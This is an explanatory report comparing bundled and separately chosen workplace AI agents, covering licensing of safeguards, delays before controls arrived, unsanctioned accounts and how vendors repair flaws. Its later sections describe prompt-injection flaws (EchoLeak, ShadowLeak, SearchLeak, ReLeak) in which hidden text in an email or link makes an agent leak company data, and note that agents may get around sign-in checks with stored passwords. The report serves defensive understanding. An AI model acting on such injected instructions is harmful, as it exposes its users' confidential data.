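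In an example from Microsoft, a company has 5,000 people with Copilot on the cheaper E3 subscription, 1,000 on E5, and 2,500 frontline workers with the required security packages. The company can buy Agent 365 for the last two groups but not for the 5,000 people on E3. It must move them to a more expensive plan before it can buy them the paid protections for agents.

Small companies qualify for Agent 365 with Microsoft 365 Business Premium. Agent 365 would cost the 40-person London design firm from the earlier example another $600 a month. Microsoft says the firm also needs the small-business versions of its Defender and Purview packages to unlock the functions, though it doesn't formally require them. The owner may notice the bill for Cowork, which the firm gets automatically, without knowing there is anything else to buy.

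Conditional Access, the tool for writing rules about sign-ins, doesn't work while security defaults are on, KBY Technologies points out, and many small organisations rely on those defaults. To restrict an agent's sign-ins, a small firm that uses them would have to buy Agent 365, turn off the defaults that protect its employees and rebuild that protection itself, which many would be wise not to try without help.

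Some customers had been using these access policies for agents without paying extra. In June, Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) announced that they would need Agent 365 or E7 to continue. By August, the wording in Microsoft's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) had changed from "will require" to "requires". Companies that had set up their protection during the test then had to pay to keep it. Vendors often charge for features that were free during testing, and nobody had promised that these would stay free.

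### How far safeguards trail behind features

When Cowork launched on 16 June 2026, it had audit logs, sensitivity labels and several tools for investigating misuse, but Microsoft listed data loss prevention as "coming soon". Microsoft said more than half of the Fortune 500 were already using Cowork by then, after a three-month preview.

On 8 September, Microsoft (2026) said it planned to preview the missing control that month and release it fully in October. Hoitingh reported on 9 November that the policies covered Cowork. The delay was therefore between three and a half months, if Microsoft released the control at the start of October, and just under five, if it did so shortly before Hoitingh's report.

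The wait was longer for ordinary Copilot. Microsoft presented it in March 2023 and began selling it to large companies that November, so it is fairer to count the wait from November.

| Product and release | Safeguard | Full release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork, June 2026 | Data loss prevention | October or early November 2026 | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Copilot, November 2023 | Rules that keep out labelled files | From late June 2025 | About 20 months |
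| Copilot, November 2023 | Scanning of prompts for sensitive data | From late March 2026 | About 29 months |
| Copilot, November 2023 | Block on outside email | Early 2027 (planned) | More than 3 years |

Microsoft announced the rules for labelled files a year after sales began (Microsoft, 2024) and says the full release followed in the summer of 2025. It also gave the dates for prompt scanning (Microsoft, 2025).

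The shorter delay for Cowork is an improvement, and bundling probably helped, because Microsoft only had to extend its existing data loss prevention. According to Hoitingh, Cowork inherits a company's existing Copilot policies, so an administrator who had written good rules for Copilot in 2025 didn't have to write them again for Cowork. A company that adds a standalone agent can't be sure its existing policies will carry over.

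But shorter delays don't necessarily mean less exposure. Cowork carries out long tasks across several programs, while the Copilot of 2023 mostly answered questions and wrote drafts. A few months without a safeguard may matter more if the product does more and large companies adopt it at once. Customers who knew the rules were missing could have kept Cowork off until the rules arrived, and some probably did.

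Meanwhile, other agents are gaining abilities. In October, *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) introduced Copilot Studio agents with their own accounts, memory and triggers that start recurring work. They can also have a mailbox and a place in the organisation chart. According to KBY Technologies, every new Copilot Studio agent now comes by default with a tool that connects it to the company's emails, files and meetings, and can write as well as read, within the company's permissions and policies. A sign-in policy for employees doesn't cover the new agent accounts, so administrators need a separate one.

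The remaining safeguards may also be late. Hoitingh's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), written on 1 December, said that most of the features Microsoft had announced at its November conference would reach public preview in January. Data loss prevention does not scan files that people attach or link to in a Copilot prompt until one of those features arrives. Microsoft's planned dates often change. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Watch, 23 November 2026* (2026) counted 31 changed dates in one week, including some for data protection. Hoitingh had expected one control, which lets regional administrators manage their own Copilot rules, to leave preview in November, but it was still in preview in December. A company that plans to turn on an agent in January because a safeguard is due that month should first check that the safeguard has arrived.

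### When Microsoft made paid logs free

Microsoft has charged for safety before and then changed its mind. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to access Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion that June, when an alert set up by its security staff went off. The alert monitored a log that records when somebody opens messages in a mailbox. The department had the log because it paid for a more expensive licence. Customers on the standard licence didn't get the log, so they couldn't have detected a similar theft this way.

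In July 2023, after criticism from US officials, Microsoft promised to include this log and others in standard licences at no extra charge, and to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. US federal agencies began getting the extra logs in February 2024.

The State Department's licence also helped people who hadn't bought it. Once the department reported its findings, Microsoft could investigate, stop the intruders and warn other victims. A log at one organisation can expose an attack on many, but each customer considers only its own risk when deciding whether to pay for logging. Customers will therefore tend to buy less of it than would be best for them as a group. The same is true of detecting attacks on agents, since every customer of a suite runs much the same software.

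Microsoft now lists audit logs of agent activity among the free capabilities, as one would hope after the 2023 intrusion. But that precedent is narrow. Microsoft changed what it charged for logs only after a serious intrusion and pressure from the US government, and the logs helped only because the State Department had written an alert and somebody responded to it.

### Should customers pay extra for protection?

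The objection to charging for safeguards is that the customers who most need protection are the least likely to buy it. A bank with a security department will buy Agent 365 if it judges the risk to be serious, but a 40-person design firm may never hear of it, even though Microsoft has already given the firm agents. Microsoft says that Copilot is about what AI can do, while "Agent 365 is about controlling what AI is allowed to do". Critics could fairly ask why customers who pay for Copilot don't automatically get Agent 365.

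Charging for safeguards may also weaken the vendor's incentive to make the basic product safer. If Microsoft limited what every agent could access by default, fewer customers would need to buy tools for limiting agents. This incentive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Microsoft has held back safeguards. The company made Agent IDs compulsory and free, although it could have charged for them.

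Microsoft can reply that the revenue pays for much more than protecting its own agents. In November it was extending Agent IDs to agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and expected to finish in December. A company that connects these platforms can keep all its agents on one list and, on some platforms, see what each agent did. Those connections cost money to build and maintain, and Microsoft has little reason to support competitors' agents for free. The bundled suite could therefore make standalone agents safer too, at least for customers who pay.

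Charging for safety controls also has some merit, because a team that sells them must keep improving them or lose customers. A free control can stay half-finished for years. For example, the off switch for self-service purchases had no proper settings page for nearly five years.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how commercial motives shape this work. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, selected 142 passages, and sorted them under 16 headings for ways a company can make agents safer for society. Microsoft said most about areas where safety coincided with its product strategy, such as agent identity and security products. It said less about commitments that would conflict with its commercial interests, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed by agents, and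 public reporting of incidents.

The study covers only what one company published, so it can't establish which protections work or whether Microsoft does more than it has disclosed. The researchers also didn't test whether other people would sort the passages the same way. But the pattern they found fits the list of paid controls. Selling safety gives Microsoft a reason to build tools that customers will buy, but hardly any reason to make promises that would only cost it money.

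Microsoft could reasonably include basic limits wherever it includes agents, and charge for managing agents across many platforms, connecting to other vendors' agents, detailed analytics, and the investigation tools that large companies use. Charging for basic limits is hardest to justify when Microsoft itself has switched on the agent. An access rule or an expiry date for the clerk's agent probably costs Microsoft little to supply once it has built the system, and a firm that never chose the agent has had no reason to budget for either.

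### Do customers set up what they have?

Even a company that owns all these controls may have configured few of them. Hoitingh thinks good governance now depends less on buying new capabilities than on discipline, such as labelling files and giving administrators only the powers they need.

Labelling alone can take weeks. Microsoft's automatic labelling handles up to 500,000 SharePoint and OneDrive files per tenant per day, so a company with 20 million unlabelled files would need at least 40 days, after deciding which files should get which label. Until the labelling is finished, a rule that keeps agents away from confidential files protects only the labelled ones.

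New rules may not work immediately either. While testing controls that included the block on outside email, Redmond (2026) found in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* that some policies took days to take effect. An administrator who tests a new rule after an hour could conclude that it is broken. It would be worse to assume, without testing, that the rule works.

The controls are also spread over several products. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) is a guide to finding the right place. Microsoft requires a licence for anyone who benefits from the paid controls, but concedes that its advice on whom to license is hard to follow because companies have "limited visibility" into who uses which agents when they write their policies. Administrators can combine two free reports, one on the number of people using agents in Copilot and one on agents' owners,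 to estimate how many licences they need.

Good figures on how many customers have configured their agent controls are hard to find. The count of 50 million registered agents comes from a list to which agents are added automatically, and sales of Agent 365 would measure only purchases. The closest evidence comes from MFA and the macro block, which most organisations seem to have left unused while they were optional. Agent controls are newer and more complicated than either, so most customers probably haven't set them up well yet.

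Microsoft could measure this most directly, because the settings are in its own cloud. It could publish what share of tenants with agents have narrowed the sharing policy, or what share have switched the ready-made data loss policy from simulation to blocking.

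## How do separately chosen agents compare?

The clerk's company could also get an invoice agent from outside its office suite by reviewing and buying a business plan of ChatGPT or Claude. Or the clerk could act alone, either by connecting a personal ChatGPT account to the company's email or by installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All of these count as standalone agents. The company can control an agent it bought about as closely as a bundled one, but it may never find out about one the clerk set up.

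### An agent the company buys

ChatGPT's default settings depend on the plan. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, apps, which let ChatGPT read or change things in other programs such as Outlook, are on by default in ChatGPT Business. New workspaces on ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for larger organisations, start with a selected set of apps, and other new apps generally stay off until an administrator allows them. ChatGPT's actions in Google Drive are also on by default in Business and off by default in Enterprise.

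ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can limit an app to certain roles, and some can keep ChatGPT out of particular shared drives. ChatGPT Business administrators can only turn each app on or off for everyone. Microsoft similarly gave Cowork to small firms automatically but left it off for large ones. A small firm therefore won't necessarily get stricter defaults by choosing its agent separately.

Suppose the clerk's company buys ChatGPT Enterprise and the clerk wants an agent that reads invoices in Outlook and purchase orders in SharePoint. It takes several people to set this up:

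1. A ChatGPT administrator allows the two apps and chooses what they may do, such as reading files but not changing them.
2. An administrator of the company's Microsoft accounts grants the permissions that some of these actions need.
3. The clerk connects a Microsoft account to ChatGPT.
4. The clerk builds the agent, if the clerk's role allows it.

The Microsoft administrator can only accept or refuse the whole request. To leave out one permission, somebody has to go back to ChatGPT and turn off every action that needs it. This is tedious, but it gives two administrators a reason to ask why an invoice agent needs so much access. When the clerk builds a bundled agent, the connection to the company's files already exists, so nobody has to ask why the agent needs it.

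The extra steps don't fix old permissions, though. Once the clerk has connected SharePoint, ChatGPT can use whatever the clerk can open there, including the forgotten salary file. An administrator could exclude the site that holds the file, but only if they knew the site was a problem.

At companies using Microsoft's software, an administrator's choice has sometimes not covered what the vendor added later. ChatGPT has a setting that deals with this problem. For many apps, the administrator can decide in advance whether to allow all new actions, only those that read information, or none. A company that chooses "none" has to approve each new action before staff can use it.

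OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes the controls on agents that employees build and share in ChatGPT. By default, a person must approve any action that changes something in another program, but whoever builds the agent can relax this requirement. Administrators can delete any agent or export its full configuration, a record of every change to it and a trace of every run. OpenAI leaves it to customers to agree on how to review, approve and undo agents' actions, and recommends that they do so before a broad rollout.

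Sharing an agent can also expose information. An agent that answers questions in Slack, the workplace chat program, generally uses a shared connection or one that its builder set up, because Slack can't pause to check each person's own access. If a payroll manager builds an agent with access to pay records and adds it to a company-wide channel, colleagues might get answers from files they can't open themselves. An administrator can prevent this by controlling who may publish agents with shared connections.

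Anthropic is also still adding security controls to Claude Enterprise, its plan for large companies. On 5 November 2026 it added a central page for security settings, a way to limit which network addresses people can sign in from, and remote sign-out, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026). Companies that bought the plan earlier went without these controls until then, as early Copilot customers went without data loss prevention.

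### A chosen product can bring its own bundle

Dots are OpenAI's always-on agents, which pursue a person's goals in the background. When OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026, Enterprise access was in beta and "off by default", according to the OpenAI release notes quoted in Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026). Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) reports that from 18 November, members of eligible Enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces could create dots unless an administrator had opted out.

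A company that reviewed ChatGPT in the spring and bought it for writing and research had an agent product by the winter, perhaps without a second review. Buying a product separately guarantees that a company makes a decision about the original purchase but not about what the vendor adds later, so ChatGPT Enterprise is now much like an office suite in this respect.

Each employee has to set up their own dot, so the change was milder than it sounds. According to OpenAI, administrators can also manage who has access to dots, which apps the dots connect to and what the dots can do with a computer.

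Microsoft kept Cowork off for most customers until it had a way to charge them, whereas OpenAI turned dots on and then postponed charging Enterprise customers until 14 January 2027, eight weeks after the change. Digital Matters noted that OpenAI had published no prices in dollars. Staff can get used to a free agent in those eight weeks, and their employer then has to pay for it or take it away. But the first bill may prompt someone to find out how many dots the company has and what they can access.

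OpenAI leaves some features off by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list a website-building tool that can't publish to the public until an administrator allows it. But ChatGPT's add-in for Microsoft Word has been on by default in ChatGPT's own settings since 1 October. A Microsoft 365 administrator must also allow the add-in, so the people who run the office suite still have some control over another vendor's product.

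### An account the employee opens alone

OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus worldwide on 2 December 2026, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Plus is a personal subscription that costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*), so the clerk could pay for it without asking anyone at work.

Personal dots have safeguards, but the clerk operates them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do on its own, and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases within ChatGPT require the user's approval. These settings protect the clerk's money and privacy, but they don't reflect which supplier contracts the company considers confidential, because the company had no part in choosing the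 settings.

The company has no administrator's page for the clerk's personal account, so it has to act where the account connects to company systems. If a dot needs a Microsoft permission that only an administrator can grant, the clerk can't complete the connection alone. However, OpenAI says that Microsoft records such permissions for OpenAI's application across the company's whole tenant. Approving the application for the business workspace may therefore make it easier for employees to connect their personal accounts.

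OpenAI offers a restriction that blocks the clerk from connecting a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, so the clerk has to use the company's workspace. It covers 29 apps, including Outlook, SharePoint, Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. But only Enterprise customers can have it, and they must ask OpenAI's support staff to turn it on. It also doesn't cut off accounts that employees connected earlier. A company that relies on Copilot and doesn't pay for ChatGPT Enterprise can't get the restriction, although its staff may be just as likely to have personal accounts.

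Dots may also be able to get around these checks. Ortiz reports that they can now sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. A dot that signs in to the company's webmail as the clerk may not need to request permission as an app. Requiring a second proof of identity might not stop it either, because the clerk would probably approve the prompt. Allowing sign-ins only from company devices should work better, since each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud.

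### A program on the employee's machine

The person who installs an open-source agent like OpenClaw decides which model it uses, what it connects to and whether it asks for approval before acting. Its default settings matter less than a commercial product's, because users can change the code as well as the options. There is also no vendor to enforce a company's rules on employees who use the agent.

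An agent installed on the clerk's laptop usually runs with the clerk's rights. If the laptop keeps copies of the company's shared files, the agent may be able to read them without anyone approving a connection. If it requests access to the clerk's Microsoft or Google mailbox, the company's rules on outside apps apply. The company can block unapproved programs on laptops it manages, but it has little control over a computer the clerk owns.

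Companies can run such agents carefully. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind internally, and gives them their own identities, closed-off environments, automatic review of their actions and monitoring, but it has engineers who can build all this. A clerk who follows an installation guide one evening will probably have none of these safeguards, so who set up an agent is a better guide to its safety than where the agent came from.

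### Bundled and standalone agents side by side

The table compares agents that could do the clerk's invoice job. For an employee working alone, the cells describe the usual results, because each person's setup differs.

| | Bundled: Copilot Studio agent | Company purchase: ChatGPT Enterprise agent | Employee's own account: a dot on ChatGPT Plus | Employee's own machine: OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
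| Identity | Its own record in the company's directory | A user's, a builder's or a shared connection | The clerk's accounts | Usually the clerk's login |
| Permissions | The company's existing file permissions | Those of the connected account, within the apps and actions allowed | Whatever the clerk can connect | Whatever the clerk's login can reach |
| Logs | In the tenant | In the workspace, and exportable | In the clerk's account; the company may see only the connection | On the machine, if it keeps any |
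| Data rules | Sensitivity labels, and data loss prevention at extra cost | Limits on drives, sites or labelled content, where available | Only those the company applies to its own systems | Only those the company applies to the device or its own systems |
| Approval of actions | Depends on how the maker builds it | Required by default for changes; the builder can relax it | The clerk decides, within OpenAI's checks | The clerk decides |
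| Removal | An administrator deletes it | An administrator deletes it | The company can cut the connection but not delete the dot | Somebody has to find it first |

The two agents on the left are much more like each other than like the two on the right. With both, an administrator can list the agents, read their logs and delete them. The ChatGPT agent has a stricter default for approving actions than many companies would set themselves. The bundled agent's advantage is that it already works with the company's accounts and labels, while the bought one must connect to them.

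A comparison of bundled and standalone agents therefore depends heavily on which standalone agents it includes. A well-managed ChatGPT Enterprise workspace would probably compare well with Copilot, while secret personal accounts would almost certainly compare badly, so an average of the two would not accurately describe either.

### When the suite manages other vendors' agents

Microsoft has extended its controls to other companies' agents, which makes the difference between bundled and standalone agents less clear. According to Microsoft, once a company connects another platform, the company's list of agents also shows who owns each outside agent and which tools it uses. Without these controls, a company may have to check a separate administrator's page for each vendor.

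OpenAI's *Introducing dots* includes plans to bring specialist dots, which organisations set up for particular jobs, to Microsoft's Agent 365. A company could then buy an agent from OpenAI and supervise it through Microsoft. The company's safety practices would depend on both vendors, so it would make little sense to credit only the suite or only the separate purchase.

Microsoft is also adding ways to find agents on employees' computers, limit what they do there and investigate them afterwards. This includes giving agents identities separate from employees', so a security team could block OpenClaw on a clerk's laptop while the clerk keeps working.

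Many of these controls were still in preview in November, and what they can do varies by platform. To connect a platform, someone must also grant access on the other vendor's side. The company can do that for its own ChatGPT workspace but not for the clerk's personal account. As a result, the company may soon find it easier to detect an OpenClaw agent on a company laptop than a dot that runs in OpenAI's cloud, even though OpenClaw sounds riskier.

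### Why the users are hard to compare

It is hard to compare the arrangements by counting incidents among Copilot and ChatGPT users, because people use the two products for different things. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82 to 89 per cent of Copilot Chat use is for work and about 10 per cent is personal. For ChatGPT, it cites a figure of 27 per cent for work, from a 2025 study of consumer accounts by Chatterji and colleagues.

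Counts and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used samples that include 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. They drew these from free and paid users and had a language model sort them by purpose. They left out educational institutions and data subject to Microsoft's EU Data Boundary. The study covers only Copilot's chat, so it omits what people do with Copilot directly in a document or an email.

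A difference this large can distort any comparison of safety. Suppose people send a million messages through each product, and one in every 100,000 work messages leaks company information, whichever product they use. If 85 per cent of Copilot's messages and 27 per cent of ChatGPT's are for work, Copilot will have 8.5 leaks and ChatGPT 2.7. Copilot looks three times as dangerous, although both products are equally safe for the same task. (The rate of leaks is invented.)

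The 27 per cent figure also doesn't mean that little work happens in personal accounts. If consumers sent four million messages through ChatGPT for every million sent through Copilot Chat, 1.08 million of the ChatGPT messages would be for work, compared with about 850,000 of the Copilot messages. The percentage doesn't measure how much company information goes into accounts the company doesn't control, or distinguish an employee who secretly uploads invoices from a self-employed bookkeeper who doesn't need anyone's permission.

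For companies, the more useful comparison would be between Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, where most people in both groups are presumably at work.

### Does a bundled agent replace secret accounts?

Whether bundling reduces the number of unprotected agents depends partly on whether employees give up the agents they already have.

Counts and colleagues found that people used Copilot more than ChatGPT users did for finding company-specific information, analysing information and getting technical help, while ChatGPT users did relatively more creative thinking. Employees may be asking Copilot about company files and then opening a personal ChatGPT account to work on ideas, in which case the bundled agent would add to unsanctioned use instead of replacing it. But the finding could be explained equally well by the two products having different users. Microsoft's records cover only activity in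 Copilot, so they don't show whether the same person also uses ChatGPT.

General surveys of AI use at work give only an upper limit on unsanctioned use. Counts and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40 per cent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 19 per cent said they used it weekly. These figures include people whose employers gave them the tool, so the share with unsanctioned use must have been smaller. AI has spread since then, so the limit is probably higher now.

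Survey results on separately chosen agents depend heavily on how the questions are worded. A question about using AI that the employer didn't provide will count someone who used it to plan a holiday at lunchtime. Asking people whether they broke company policy will miss everyone whose company has no policy, and some people will be reluctant to admit it. It would be more useful to ask which account people used, whether they entered company information, and whether they also had an approved agent for the same task.

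Even then, a company would need to ask employees about outside AI accounts both before and after it turned the bundled agent on, and compare the results with those for similar staff who didn't get it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 200 employees in one department use outside accounts, and that six months after the department gets Copilot, 66 do. If the number in a similar department without Copilot rose from 60 to 90 over the same months, the bundled agent probably kept about 24 people from using outside accounts. Because AI use is growing quickly nearly everywhere, a before-and-after figure alone will tend to make bundling look worse than it is.

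Companies that buy the product their employees already use may have a more direct way to reduce secret accounts. If a company has proved to OpenAI that it owns its email domain, OpenAI requires some employees who join the company's Enterprise workspace to move or close their personal ChatGPT workspace. Since October 2026, they have had seven days to do so, and they can't enter the Enterprise workspace until they have. The rule presumably doesn't cover accounts under private email addresses. But turning on Copilot does nothing to an employee's ChatGPT account, so a separate purchase could do more for safety in this respect than a bundled agent.

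### Careful companies may choose differently

Even a comparison limited to companies has a selection problem, because companies that seek out an agent may already be more careful than others.

Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. Whether the agent is bundled or bought separately, 80 per cent of the careful companies protect their agents well, compared with 20 per cent of the careless ones. Suppose also that 60 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones buy an agent separately, and the rest use the bundled one.

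| How they got the agent | Careful companies | Careless companies | Well protected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought separately | 60 | 20 | 52 of 80 | 65% |
| Came with the suite | 40 | 80 | 48 of 120 | 40% |

The way these 200 companies got their agents made no difference to how careful they were, because a careless company that switched to a separate purchase would be as careless as before. A survey of the companies would still find a gap of 25 percentage points, which a vendor of standalone agents could advertise.

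The bias could also run the other way, because some companies buy a separate agent out of impatience with the suite's limits, and these companies may take more risks than average. Many companies will also have both kinds of agent, with one security team overseeing both. Researchers can partly correct for differences between companies by comparing those of the same size and industry, but the available data may not measure how careful a company is.

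Counts and colleagues measure what people use Copilot Chat for, and the vendors' documents list controls that customers may or may not use. Neither the study nor the documents compare safety practices for bundled and separately chosen agents, so they can't show whether a company would have better permissions, fuller records or fewer forgotten agents if it had bought its agent separately.

Vendors' rollout schedules could provide some better evidence. In October, small firms that buy Copilot Business directly from Microsoft began getting Cowork automatically, before those that buy it through an IT supplier. Microsoft chose the dates, not the firms. A researcher with access to both groups' settings could check whether the firms that got Cowork earlier also tightened their file sharing earlier. Firms with a supplier may get more help, so it would be fairer to compare how much each group changed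 than how well protected each was at the start.

That would measure the effect of having an agent switched on, but not the effect of where the agent came from. To measure the effect of its source, a bank with several hundred similar branches could randomly assign half of them the suite's agent and the other half an agent it had bought separately. After a year, it could count the agents without owners, the files open to too many people and the personal AI accounts in each group.

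## When a bundled agent fails, is the damage wider or the repair faster?

Comparing bank branches would miss failures caused by mistakes in Microsoft's own software. Such a mistake could expose every branch that uses the bundled agent, along with thousands of other companies, no matter how carefully each had set its permissions. But Microsoft can also repair the software for all of them at once.

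### One crop, one disease

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that relying on one operating system carries the same risk as growing only one crop, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm that could infect one computer could infect nearly any other. Buying more Windows computers would give no protection because they would all have the same flaws, so only a mixture of systems would limit an attack.

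They saw bundling as part of the problem because Microsoft had tied Office to Windows, which made both harder to replace and, in their view, more complex and so more prone to flaws. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. The trade association that published the paper had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

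One critic, Gartenberg, replied that attackers go after any popular system. He pointed out in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that Macintosh users had regular trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a larger share of the market. If he was right, a second popular agent would also attract attackers.

Diversity also does less for a single company than for a whole economy. Suppose each agent product has a 10 per cent chance per year of a flaw that attackers exploit against all its customers. If 100 companies use the same product, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them become victims in a given year. If they divide evenly among five products, the expected number of victims is still ten, but the chance of losing all 100 in one year falls to 1 in 100,000. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the products' flaws are unrelated.)

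Each company's own risk is 10 per cent either way. If a company adopts two products for safety, its risk rises to 19 per cent because either one could leak its email. It also has two sets of settings to maintain. The benefit of diversity goes mostly to people who need some hospitals or banks to keep working when others fail. That may interest a regulator, but it gives an administrator little reason to choose an unusual agent.

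Microsoft later tried to get some of the benefit of diversity within a single product. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms, which gave Geer a sense of "total vindication". Copilot's use of models from more than one company could help in a similar way if a hidden instruction works on one model but not another, but it wouldn't help against a flaw in the software around the models.

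### Repairs that nobody has to install

Part of the 2003 argument was that repairs were slow. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days, and Geer and colleagues thought few users could keep up. Many people didn't understand the patches, and operators of critical systems couldn't risk installing one without testing it. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm had been available for six months when the worm struck.

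Companies that run software on their own computers are still vulnerable to a flaw until they install the fix. Microsoft's November 2026 update fixed roughly 1,090 flaws across Windows, Office, Azure and other products (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). One was a flaw in Outlook that attackers were already exploiting (Kovacs, 2026, *Exploited Outlook Zero-Day Among 1,094 Flaws Patched by Microsoft*).

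By contrast, in all five cases in the table the vendor made the repair in its own cloud, and customers had nothing to install.

| Case | Found or reported | Fixed | Who could be affected | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | Companies using Copilot | None known |
| ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | People who had connected Gmail to its research tool | No public victims |
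| Confidential emails, in Copilot Chat | 21 January 2026 | February 2026 | Companies relying on labels to keep emails from Copilot | Copilot processed emails it should have skipped |
| SearchLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | By early June 2026 | Early June 2026 | Copilot users who clicked a harmful link | None known |
| ReLeak, three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Companies using Copilot | None known |

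EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw that could have let an outsider extract a company's internal data from Copilot by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click anything. The security firm Aim found the flaw and told Microsoft privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft had begun repairs by April, finished them in May and knew of no attacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim published the details on 11 June, and did so only because the repair was complete.

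Whether the repair comes before disclosure matters as much as how fast it comes. When a vendor publishes a patch for installed software, attackers can study it and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The EchoLeak flaw no longer worked by the time attackers could read about it.

But the repair still took about four months, and customers had no warning during that time, so a hospital that would have turned Copilot off until May didn't know to do so. Microsoft could hardly have warned thousands of companies without also alerting attackers, so secrecy was probably the right policy. However, every customer then depended on Microsoft's judgement of how urgent the repair was.

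Other repairs have taken similar amounts of time. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that attackers could exploit only if the victim clicked a link. Researchers discovered it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July.

The three ReLeak flaws became public only on 3 December 2026, when the security company Cato Networks published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, they let an unread email make Copilot act against the company that received it. Microsoft first fixed the flaw it rated critical, 28 to 50 days after the report. The slowest repair took 87 to 109 days. These figures are ranges because *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives an exact day for each repair but only a range of dates for the three reports. Cato knows of no real attacks, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks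 on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

With central repair, every customer gets a fix almost immediately once Microsoft has one, but writing the fix can take months.

### The same weakness again

Microsoft has fixed each of these flaws but not their common cause, which is that Copilot can't reliably tell an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction. Faisal reports Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Each new ability Copilot gained, such as creating files or running code, added another way company data could leak.

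The data security company Varonis found SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that came between EchoLeak and ReLeak. It could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft fixed it in early June 2026, before Varonis published its findings on June 15, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. NopalCyber knew of no attacks that used it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found and Microsoft had fixed centrally.

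Central repair therefore works well against a particular flaw but much less well against a type of flaw. Now that Microsoft has fixed ReLeak, customers can stop worrying about those three flaws, but they should still assume that someone will find a fourth. Tighter file permissions limit the damage from both known and unknown flaws.

Unlike Slammer and the macro viruses, none of these flaws has spread by itself. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so an attacker using EchoLeak would have had to write to each target. Some newer agents have mailboxes and can send messages, so this limit may not last. If an attack began to spread from one company's agents to another's, the size of the suite's customer base would matter as much as it did in 2003, although Microsoft could stop every copy of the agent at once.

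### Who runs the agent matters more than who sold it

ShadowLeak affected a standalone product, ChatGPT's research tool. Hidden instructions in an email could have made the tool send private information from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). OpenAI's repair was at least as quick as Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, because ChatGPT also runs on its maker's computers.

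The advantage of central repair therefore comes from hosting rather than bundling. A company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise gets much the same advantage as one that uses Copilot. Agents that aren't bundled can have the same weakness, too. When EchoLeak became public, Willison wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Aim's own account, Ravia (2025), which has the same title, warned that the problem might affect other chatbots and agents that look things up in a company's documents.

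Some flaws in bundled agents, however, need the customer's help to fix. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw that affected older versions of the Android app, and STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists security updates for 20 affected products. Users with an old version on their phones had to update it. STAR Labs recorded no attacks, but the case shows that an agent described as a "cloud agent" can also have a program on the user's device.

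OpenClaw is the clearest contrast to bundled agents because each user runs a separate copy. If somebody finds a flaw, the developers can publish a fix, but a clerk's laptop stays vulnerable until the clerk installs it. The company's administrator may not know there is anything to install. No central service can force the update on everyone or confirm that everyone has it.

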